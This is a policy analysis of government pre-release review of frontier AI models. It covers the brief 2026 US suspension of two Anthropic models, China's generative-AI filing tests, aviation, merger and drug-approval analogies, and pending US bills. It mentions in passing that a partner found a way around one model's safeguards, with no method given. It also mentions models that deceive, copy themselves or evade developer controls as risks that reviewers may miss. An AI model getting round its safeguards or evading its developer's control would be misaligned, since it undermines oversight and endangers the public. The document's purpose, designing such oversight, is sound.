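On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Anthropic received a directive under one of those laws to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and it was already on sale. The company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern behind it.

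The government had acted because a partner company reported a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. The CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. In a public post he described the work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve" Fable, which is hard to reconcile with a system that has no preclearance.

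In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives these terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. None of the terms specifies a repair to Fable, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the flaw in eighteen days or officials decided after a closer look that it hadn't been very dangerous.

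On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had shown officials its plans for the model, limited the launch at their request, and shared the partners' names with the government. The company said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general launch. Nobody has published a fault found in those twelve days. Capable testers may have found nothing wrong, or very little testing may have taken place.

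The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. It is right about the pressure. OpenAI had watched a competitor lose its two best products a fortnight earlier, and a request means something different after that. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. (Whether governments should have such a power at all is a separate argument.)

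The government has shown that it will act on a fault once it believes the fault exists, so the second probability in the formula from the Heron example is high. The first probability is unknown, because a business partner found and reported the weakness in Fable after release, which might have happened without any federal testers.

### A framework nobody outside has read

The White House produced a voluntary framework for the August deadline but did not publish it. An official told Semafor that the work had finished on schedule and that officials would brief companies the same day (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote in September that the hacking benchmark "appeared to slip" past its deadline.

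Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups has asked for the framework to be published. Smaller developers that have never seen the standard can hardly prepare for it, which puts them at a disadvantage to large rivals that attended the briefing.

According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even disclose whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", but little else is publicly known about any review under the framework.

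Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records and received 132 pages that revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) raises the possibility that the framework could stop a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments, in which case the British institute could lose the access that made its best work possible.

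Some of the secrecy is defensible. A published hacking benchmark would help developers train for the test, and it could show attackers what the government worries about. Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody can certify a model as safe yet, so the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities. By that standard, a review could succeed even if nobody asked the developer to change the model. But the reasons for hiding test questions don't justify hiding how many models officials have reviewed, how long the reviews took, or whether a developer changed anything.

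CAISI stopped publishing its assessments over the same months. In June, unnamed sources told reporters that officials including the national cyber director had asked it to do so while the order took effect, though its internal testing continued. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI, which had no power over developers but had staff who knew how to test models.

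By November the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, and his successor had lasted a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the institute's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the institute's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will soften the institute's findings, while others think it could bring the institute more influence and money.

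The latest addition is an accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. It is not legally binding and says companies "should" adopt four layers of control, including outside auditors, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors would start more than a year before the first ones in Illinois, but the companies will choose them, and the White House statement set no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

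### China's filing system

China has reviewed far more AI services before launch than any other country. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot. The rules exempt services kept for research or internal use. An app built on someone else's approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

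The assessment was described in a technical document from February 2024, which a national standard with similar tests replaced in November 2025. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers political and other banned content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individual rights, and accuracy in specialised services.

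The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so it can't pass by refusing everything. Western safety frameworks mostly lack a limit like the second one.

The refusal threshold is less impressive, because a model can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. Heron's 97% refusal rate would have passed, and that figure would not have revealed the unfiltered interface.

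The regulator doesn't rely on the developer's figures alone. Companies file their question sets and blocked keywords with a provincial office, and officials put their own questions to the model. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 on one company whose review took months. Reviewers came to the company's office, and the company failed the first time without a clear explanation. It asked its competitors what they had done, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt.

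This is substantive engagement by the definition used for Heron, because reviewers looked for faults and found some, and the company could not launch until it had dealt with them. The regulator had approved 302 services this way by the end of 2024 and 346 by March 2025. It publishes the names of approved services, but not the test results or the number of applicants it turned away.

The scrutiny follows the state's priorities. Under the 2024 document, developers are asked to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but the tests have no category for any of these dangers. A reviewer can check for political content by typing questions and reading the answers, and officials know roughly what a wrong answer looks like. Checking whether a model could help a skilled biologist make a weapon takes specialists and weeks of work. The Chinese case is therefore good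 evidence that compulsory review can change products, but only weak evidence that it would catch the faults that Western laws address.

### The 737 MAX and a reviewer who learned from the applicant

Sanger observes that Boeing can't certify its own aircraft as ready to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificate, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything, and American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. When certification of the Boeing 737 MAX began, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

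The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In the original design, it acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail's horizontal surface by 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

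Some FAA engineers knew about the change, but the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of its training report. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived that group. In Boeing's own simulator, a test pilot had also taken more than ten seconds to respond to a related failure and judged the outcome catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that Boeing hadn't given the FAA this result.

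A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

Deception was only part of the problem. The panel found that information about MCAS was scattered across documents, and that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete system. An official who read each document carefully could still have missed the danger. To notice it, she would have needed to know the aircraft well enough to ask what had changed since the last version, and most people with that knowledge worked for Boeing.

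The FAA also made a mistake that more knowledge wouldn't have prevented. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency relied on instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash happened about three months later.

AI testers can easily end up in the FAA's position. Developers often give them an early version of a model and keep training it during the tests. Suppose the British institute receives Heron in April and finds that it can't break into a well-defended network. In May the developer gives Heron a new tool for running code but doesn't tell the institute, because the engineers consider the tool a product feature. The finding is still accurate for the version the institute tested, but customers will get a different system.

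A reviewer can guard against this by requiring a list of every change since the handover and repeating a few important tests on the final version. Congress did something similar for aviation in 2020, when it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and limited the FAA's freedom to delegate work on new or unusual features before reviewing them. The AI equivalent would be for developers and their auditors to run the familiar tests while government staff test the new abilities themselves. Testing new abilities costs more, and a $10 million institute couldn't do much of it.

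### Who reads model reports in Brussels

The EU AI Office relies on developers for information about their models more than the testing institutes do, because it routinely receives only documents. The Commission can demand further information and impose fines, but evaluating a model report well takes people who have tested models.

The Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Many of the staff fund research or promote the use of AI in Europe, and one unit deals with AI safety. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can alert it to a systemic risk. The panel may be the most useful of these resources, because its members don't depend on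 developers for what they know.

Because of the confidentiality rules, little is public about what the office does with the reports, and a developer is unlikely to announce that an official found a mistake.

The number of reviewers may matter less than their skills. Suppose eight developers each file four model reports a year, and a careful review takes three people three weeks. That comes to 288 person-weeks, or between six and seven full-time reviewers. Reviewing updated reports might double that. The office could find that many people among its existing staff, but recruiting people with the right skills may be harder, because someone who can judge a test of biological misuse can earn several times a Commission salary at the company that ran the test.

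A small team couldn't repeat every test in every report, but it could rerun a few randomly chosen tests on the released model, and the developer wouldn't know in advance which ones. If a developer had misdescribed two tests out of twenty, rerunning one would expose the problem 10% of the time, and rerunning five would expose it about 45% of the time.

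## Waiting periods and the power to refuse release

A waiting period gives officials time to check a developer's disclosure before the model is released. An official who reruns five of Heron's tests may need two weeks to find that the developer misdescribed one of them. If customers already have the model by then, she has to withdraw it from them. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

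A waiting period doesn't have to delay a release. Heron's developer finished testing on 24 April and planned to release on 1 June. If it filed its model report on 27 April, a 30-day wait would end on 27 May, five days before the planned release. The developer loses time only if it files late, changes the model after filing, or the reviewer finds a problem.

### Starting and stopping the clock

If the waiting period starts when the developer files any report, the developer can file a thin one and wait. Starting the period only when an official accepts the report as complete would prevent this, but the official could then delay a release by repeatedly finding the report incomplete. The FDA deals with this by giving itself 60 days to decide whether a new drug application is complete enough to review. An AI agency could probably decide in five working days, and the report would count as complete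 if the agency hadn't objected by then.

Changes to the model are harder to handle. When Heron gains its code-running tool in May, the April report no longer describes the whole product. A rule that restarted the full 30 days after every change would tempt developers to call changes minor or hold back security fixes. It seems more sensible to require a shorter wait, perhaps ten days, for the tests that the change affects.

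The rule for what happens if the waiting period ends before the agency decides determines who bears the consequences of the delay. If the developer may then release the model, a busy agency may not finish its review in time, but if the developer must keep waiting, an official can block the model by doing nothing.

Reviewers can have the power to comment on a release, impose conditions on it or refuse it. Heron's problem was a single interface, so a condition requiring that interface to stay closed would have been enough, though debates about AI tend to concentrate on refusal.

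Three long-running American procedures make these choices differently.

| | Merger notification | Drug approval | Environmental review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who waits | Companies planning a merger above a size threshold, roughly $130 million | Any company with a new drug | Federal agencies, and anyone who needs their permits or money |
| How long | 30 days for most deals | A target of six or ten months, usually after the 60-day check | Up to two years for a full study |
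| What lengthens the wait | A "second request" for documents, which usually holds the deal until 30 days after both companies comply | A major late addition to the application | An extension by the agency, after consulting the applicant |
| If time runs out | The companies may merge | The drug stays off the market | The applicant can ask a court to set a new deadline |
| What the reviewer can do | Ask a judge to stop the deal, or settle for conditions | Refuse, or approve with conditions | Study the effects and disclose them |

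### A short wait for nearly every merger

Congress created the merger waiting period in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Until then, the government often challenged a merger after the companies had combined their factories and staff, and courts struggled to separate them.

Most deals now pass through quickly. In the 2022 fiscal year, companies notified the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of 3,152 transactions, and the agencies issued second requests, which begin a deeper review, in 47. In 2023, they issued them in 37 of 1,805. About 98% of the deals avoided the deeper review, which can take many months and cost the companies millions of dollars.

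To block a merger, the agencies have to persuade a federal judge, but many companies abandon a deal rather than spend a year in court. A buyer that thinks the staff need a little longer can also avoid the threat of a second request by withdrawing its filing and submitting it again, which gives the staff another 30 days.

In December 2000, Congress raised the main size threshold for these notices from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. The agencies kept their full power to challenge the newly exempt mergers but no longer received advance notice of them. The economist Thomas Wollmann reported in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) that investigations of these mergers fell to almost zero, while the number of them between competitors rose sharply. He attributed effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the exemption.

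The study didn't measure whether those mergers raised prices. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a government is unlikely to miss the launch of a famous model, though it could easily miss a developer's decision to use an unreleased model throughout the company, or a capable model just below a compute threshold. Wollmann's result suggests that governments would rarely use a power to intervene in those less visible cases unless someone had to notify them.

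### Drug reviewers who can refuse

The FDA often refuses to approve a new drug when a company first applies. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and colleagues, 2014) examined 302 applications for novel drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them (151) on first submission. It approved another 71 after the companies resubmitted, with a median delay of 435 days. The other 80 were still unapproved when the study ended.

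The FDA turned down half of all first applications, so its reviewers were clearly doing more than checking that every section was filled in. A safety review of AI models would probably refuse far fewer, because reviewers wouldn't normally consider whether a model is useful. Many of the FDA's objections concerned whether the drug worked, including doubts about the dose or about what the trial had measured. Such weaknesses appeared in about three-quarters of the applications that never succeeded and two-fifths of those that succeeded later. A better comparison is the share of applications with safety deficiencies, which was 80 of 302, or about 26%.

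The researchers worked at the FDA, and their data can't show how many refusals were mistakes. Delays this long would also be a problem for AI, because a developer that had to wait 435 days would often be releasing a model that its competitors had already overtaken.

The FDA's deadlines may also affect the quality of its decisions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before those dates. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning.

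These estimates are based on few cases. The range for withdrawals was 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records didn't support the finding. Carpenter's group corrected some of its data but stood by its conclusion. In a 2012 article, he and other colleagues again linked approvals just before deadlines to later safety problems.

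The problems may have arisen because reviewers hurried. Or difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, in which case the deadline might not have caused the problems. Until better evidence appears, an AI agency should assume that hurrying causes some of them, because guarding against it takes little effort. The agency could require reviewers to list their unfinished checks before each deadline, so that a model released by default doesn't appear to have passed every check.

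### Environmental studies without a required outcome

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but it doesn't require the agencies to protect the environment. The Supreme Court settled this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State.

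In its study, the Forest Service had warned of harm to a herd of mule deer. A lower court required a complete plan for reducing that harm before the project went ahead. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action" and that the Forest Service could lawfully have decided that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire herd.

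Courts could still send a poor study back, which gave agencies a reason to be thorough. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court limited that check. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal board had written a study of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court rejected it for too little analysis of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. The majority told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a study should cover and in how much detail.

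Projects do seem to change during these studies. The law professor John Ruple and the economist Mark Capone compared energy companies' original proposals for oil and gas fields in the Mountain West with the versions that agencies approved. The approved versions generally had smaller predicted effects on the environment. But the comparison relies on forecasts, and a company that expects to bargain may begin with an inflated proposal. Other environmental laws also apply to the same projects, so the study requirement may not be the only cause of the reductions.

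Full environmental studies have been slow, taking four and a half years on average according to a 2020 calculation by the White House environmental council. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit and capped most studies at 150 pages.

If AI followed the environmental model, a reviewer would have the right to comment and the developer would have to reply, but no one could refuse release. That could work reasonably well for faults like Heron's, which a developer is willing to fix once it knows about them. It would do little to stop a developer that understands a danger and wants to release anyway.

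### How much review fits into 30 days

A 30-day waiting period contains about 21 working days, so an agency with four reviewers has about 84 reviewer-days. If three developers file at the same time, each model gets about 28.

The careful review imagined for the EU AI Office, in which three people work for three weeks, takes 45 reviewer-days. The agency could do one such review in the month and have 39 reviewer-days left, six too few for another. If it divided its time equally among the three models, each would get about 60% of the time a careful review takes.

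Merger practice suggests a better use of the time. The reviewers could spend eight reviewer-days screening each model, 24 in total, and then 45 of the remaining 60 on the one that worried them most. If two models looked worrying, the agency would need 114 reviewer-days, 30 more than it has. The team of four could do that extra work in about seven and a half working days, so a single two-week extension, limited to those two models, would be enough.

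When a review deadline is fixed and cannot be extended, the amount of scrutiny a model receives depends on the agency's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the American testing institute. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testing was unfinished at the deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed, and a government that disliked the law could weaken it by leaving posts vacant.

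If developers must wait for the agency to finish its review, they have a reason to want the agency well staffed. Drug companies came to accept user fees partly because slow reviews kept their products off the market. But this works only if the fees pay for reviewers, and if companies can't persuade the agency to hurry instead.

### What the federal AI proposals would do

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals on frontier AI safety. The strictest, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would work much like drug approval. Developers could not put an advanced system on the market until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The least strict, a draft described in IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*,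 relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, falls between these. It repeats California's formula, so a developer could publish its report at the moment of release, with no waiting period. But the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

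The bill's definitions make this test less demanding than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's law does, and an imminent one as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Because "present" describes the risk and not when the harm might happen, a secretary could argue that a model qualifies today even if the disaster might be years away, although a court might read the phrase more narrowly.

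Suppose the secretary decides in late May that Heron's unfiltered interface presents such a risk. She must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. If the developer refuses to fix it, she can serve a provisional order, say on 25 May. The order can cover the interface alone, because the bill allows restrictions on particular users, uses or channels of access.

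The developer has until 4 June to request a hearing. If it asks on the last day, she has until 4 July to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 9 July at the latest. To keep the interface closed, she must issue a final order with written findings before then. That order lasts 90 days, and she can renew it only on the facts at the time of renewal. She also bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

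A judge ordinarily cannot consider the case until the final order, which could come more than six weeks after the interface closed. The exception is a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

Under FRONTIER, warnings would come mostly from government-licensed private assessors called independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. The assessor would report at least every six months, and within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. An under secretary could also demand an extra assessment after a major change to a model.

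None of these assessments has to come before a particular release. If the assessor finished its work on Heron's predecessor in March, it might not examine Heron properly until September. The bill lets the secretary act on a fault but does much less to ensure that someone finds it in time. Wollmann's mergers are a reason to take that gap seriously. However, unlike California's law, the bill requires the under secretary to review developers' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

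The office that would read those summaries hardly exists yet, and it would have many other jobs. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists several, including writing rules for assessors, licensing them, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. Developers would pay fees, but the bill sets them to cover the registration scheme, so the reviews would depend on money from Congress.

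In November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another House bill, the SAFE AI Act, while they continued to take advice on its wording. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before a system goes into wide use. Whether this produces a review before release depends on drafting choices such as who must approve the homework. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a separate SAFE AI Act, built around testing led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).)

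Senators have also discussed letting the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a proposal that would let companies challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they also considered letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework is more specific about timing. It would have independent auditors check before release that developers meet federal safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

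### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, much as the government must go to court to block a merger. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than FRONTIER.

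Anthropic's draft bill would apply only to the largest AI developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would regularly review those developers and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

Heron would be a difficult case for Commerce. Officials could show that the unfiltered interface answered 42% of dangerous biology questions, but they would need to persuade a judge that this created an imminent risk of mass casualties. The developer's experts would reply that the answers were incomplete or that an attacker would also need a laboratory, and the judge could reasonably side with the developer. A power with such a high threshold is suited to rare emergencies. Most faults would still be fixed only if a reviewer noticed them and the developer agreed to repair them.

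Requiring an agency to get a judge's approval to block a release would probably add less delay than it seems. In an emergency, federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, even before hearing the other side. Gathering convincing evidence would take longer. Agencies that review mergers go to court with documents that both companies had to hand over during the waiting period, and an AI agency would need similar access.

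Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The wait would start before public release and apply to internal use, where outsiders currently see least. It would be difficult to enforce, because officials would need a way to tell whether engineers were using the model to design the next one or to fix ordinary code.

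### The administration's opposition

President Trump has rejected new rules of this kind. The June executive order on model testing explicitly created no mandatory licence, although officials later put heavy pressure on developers. In September, Trump said that existing law already gave the government enough tools. He also asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

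His veto matters even after the Democrats' victories in the November elections. If every member votes, overriding it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they would need 11 votes from outside the party in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

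FRONTIER was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte.

### The objection from delay

Opponents argue that waiting periods keep useful products from people and help competitors abroad. For example, a model that finds software vulnerabilities could help defenders repair them, and delaying its release could leave them open for longer.

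The total delay depends heavily on whether every model waits the same length of time. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault and reviewers catch half of those faults, or one for every twenty models they review. If all twenty models wait 30 days, catching that one fault takes 600 days of delay in total. If seventeen leave review after a ten-day screening and three stay for 45 days, the total is 305 days. Developers who file early would lose less time in either case.

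In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a maximum period for federal reviews, after which release would be allowed by default. To delay a release further, the government would have to cite a legal power and give its reasons. She notes that the current federal arrangement doesn't define when its 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends.

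Her proposal would prevent indefinite delay, but on its own it would reward developers for filing during the agency's busiest month. The best compromise is probably to allow one extension, and only if the reviewer identifies a suspected fault in writing, so that the agency couldn't extend a review merely because it had fallen behind. The hospital trials and drug studies don't test this exact rule, so the case for it is based mainly on merger practice and arithmetic.

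### The objection from capture

Reviewers may come to share the companies' point of view, especially if they hope to work for one of them later. The Boeing case is a precedent for this. But a regulator can take an industry's money and still refuse its products. The FDA collected fees from drug companies throughout the years in which it turned down half of their first applications.

Who chooses the reviewer matters more. A drug company must apply to the FDA and can't look for a more lenient reviewer. Under FRONTIER, a developer would hire its own assessor, and Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Even then, an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, FRONTIER would require assessors to show that they are independent of the industry and allow the government to revoke their licences.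 Having the agency assign assessors would remove that incentive more directly.

Capture can also mean that large companies use a review to keep out small ones. High revenue thresholds reduce that danger, but they leave some capable newcomers outside the system. Publishing the criteria would help the smaller developers that are still covered.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to give the government, rather than AI companies, the power to set binding safety standards. They also called for compulsory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. This would limit companies' influence over the criteria but put more weight on officials' judgement, which critics on the other side fear most.

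### The objection from political abuse

A president who can block a model can use that power against a company he dislikes. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for compulsory vetting but takes this danger seriously because of the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. It notes that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently from the suspended Fable 5, though the two had similar abilities, and asks whether Anthropic's poor relations with the administration explain the difference. The government never published enough information to answer the question.

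The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* calls for a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and a judge's involvement before any shutdown. It cites Anthropic's draft, with its figures of 50 people or $1 billion, as an attempt at such a threshold, but leaves open where the line should be. Such figures are less objective than they look, because an official has to predict casualties before a release rather than count them after a disaster, and two honest experts could disagree by a factor of a thousand. The threshold limits how small a danger the government may act on, but people can still disagree widely about how likely that danger is.

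A criterion based on a test, such as withstanding 200 hours of expert attacks, would be harder to bend. Officials could publish the rule while keeping the attack methods secret. De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds for encryption strength and computer performance with classified assessments.

Written reasons make a pretext easier to expose if someone independent reads them soon enough. FRONTIER's six-week wait for a judge is a weakness, because it could ruin a launch even if the developer eventually won. A secretary could perhaps act alone for ten days and then need a court order. The ten-day figure is a guess, but it would allow time to respond to a real emergency without shutting a company down for six weeks.

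FRONTIER would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage improvised orders like the one in June, but it might not prevent them, because an administration could give a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign nationals.

Appeals protect companies from unfair refusals, but they don't prevent unfair approvals. If officials approve a dangerous model because its developer is friendly with the White House, the developer won't complain, and the people at risk may never hear about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asks for a fair and clearly defined procedure for stopping a release, but a decision to allow one needs a procedure too. FRONTIER would make the secretary publish her final orders and her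 reasons for lifting them, but she wouldn't have to publish anything if she looked at Heron and chose not to act.

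## Enforcing the duty to disclose

Every reviewer described so far, from the AI Office to the commerce secretary, depends on the developer to file a report and tell the truth in it. A developer can fail to do this in four ways, and each needs a different method to detect it.

| Failure | In Heron's case | How to detect it | Who can do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not filing | No report exists | Compare a list of releases with a list of reports | Anyone, if it is clear which models need one |
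| Filing late | The report appears three weeks after release | Compare two dates | Anyone, if somebody recorded when the report appeared |
| Filing something empty | "Heron resists misuse" | Compare the report with the required contents | A trained reader |
| Filing something false | The developer claims that it tested the unfiltered interface | Repeat the test, or obtain the company's records | Employees, outside testers with access, investigators with subpoenas |

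An agency can easily find missing reports if it knows who should have filed. The California Privacy Protection Agency, for example, has brought actions against data brokers for failing to register and pay their annual fee, as Shen and colleagues note. Proving that a reported biology test never took place takes much more work. An agency with a small staff will therefore tend to pursue missing paperwork, although a false report is probably more dangerous.

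But many agencies haven't pursued even missing paperwork.

### Clinical trials without results

A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the trial. Researchers are more likely to publish successes, so doctors otherwise see a skewed selection of the evidence. Congress allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, so a sponsor a year late with one trial could owe $3.65 million.

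*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of them, and for 63.8% when late reports are included. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. The odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-industry sponsors, and sponsors that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. These differences are mildly encouraging for AI, where the duties fall on a few large companies with legal departments.

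Publicly funded researchers were no more reliable. In 2022, the health department's inspector general reported on 72 trials that the National Institutes of Health had run or funded, with results due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had reported results on time for 35 trials, late for 12 and not at all for 25. The institutes had continued to fund new work by some of the researchers who hadn't reported their results.

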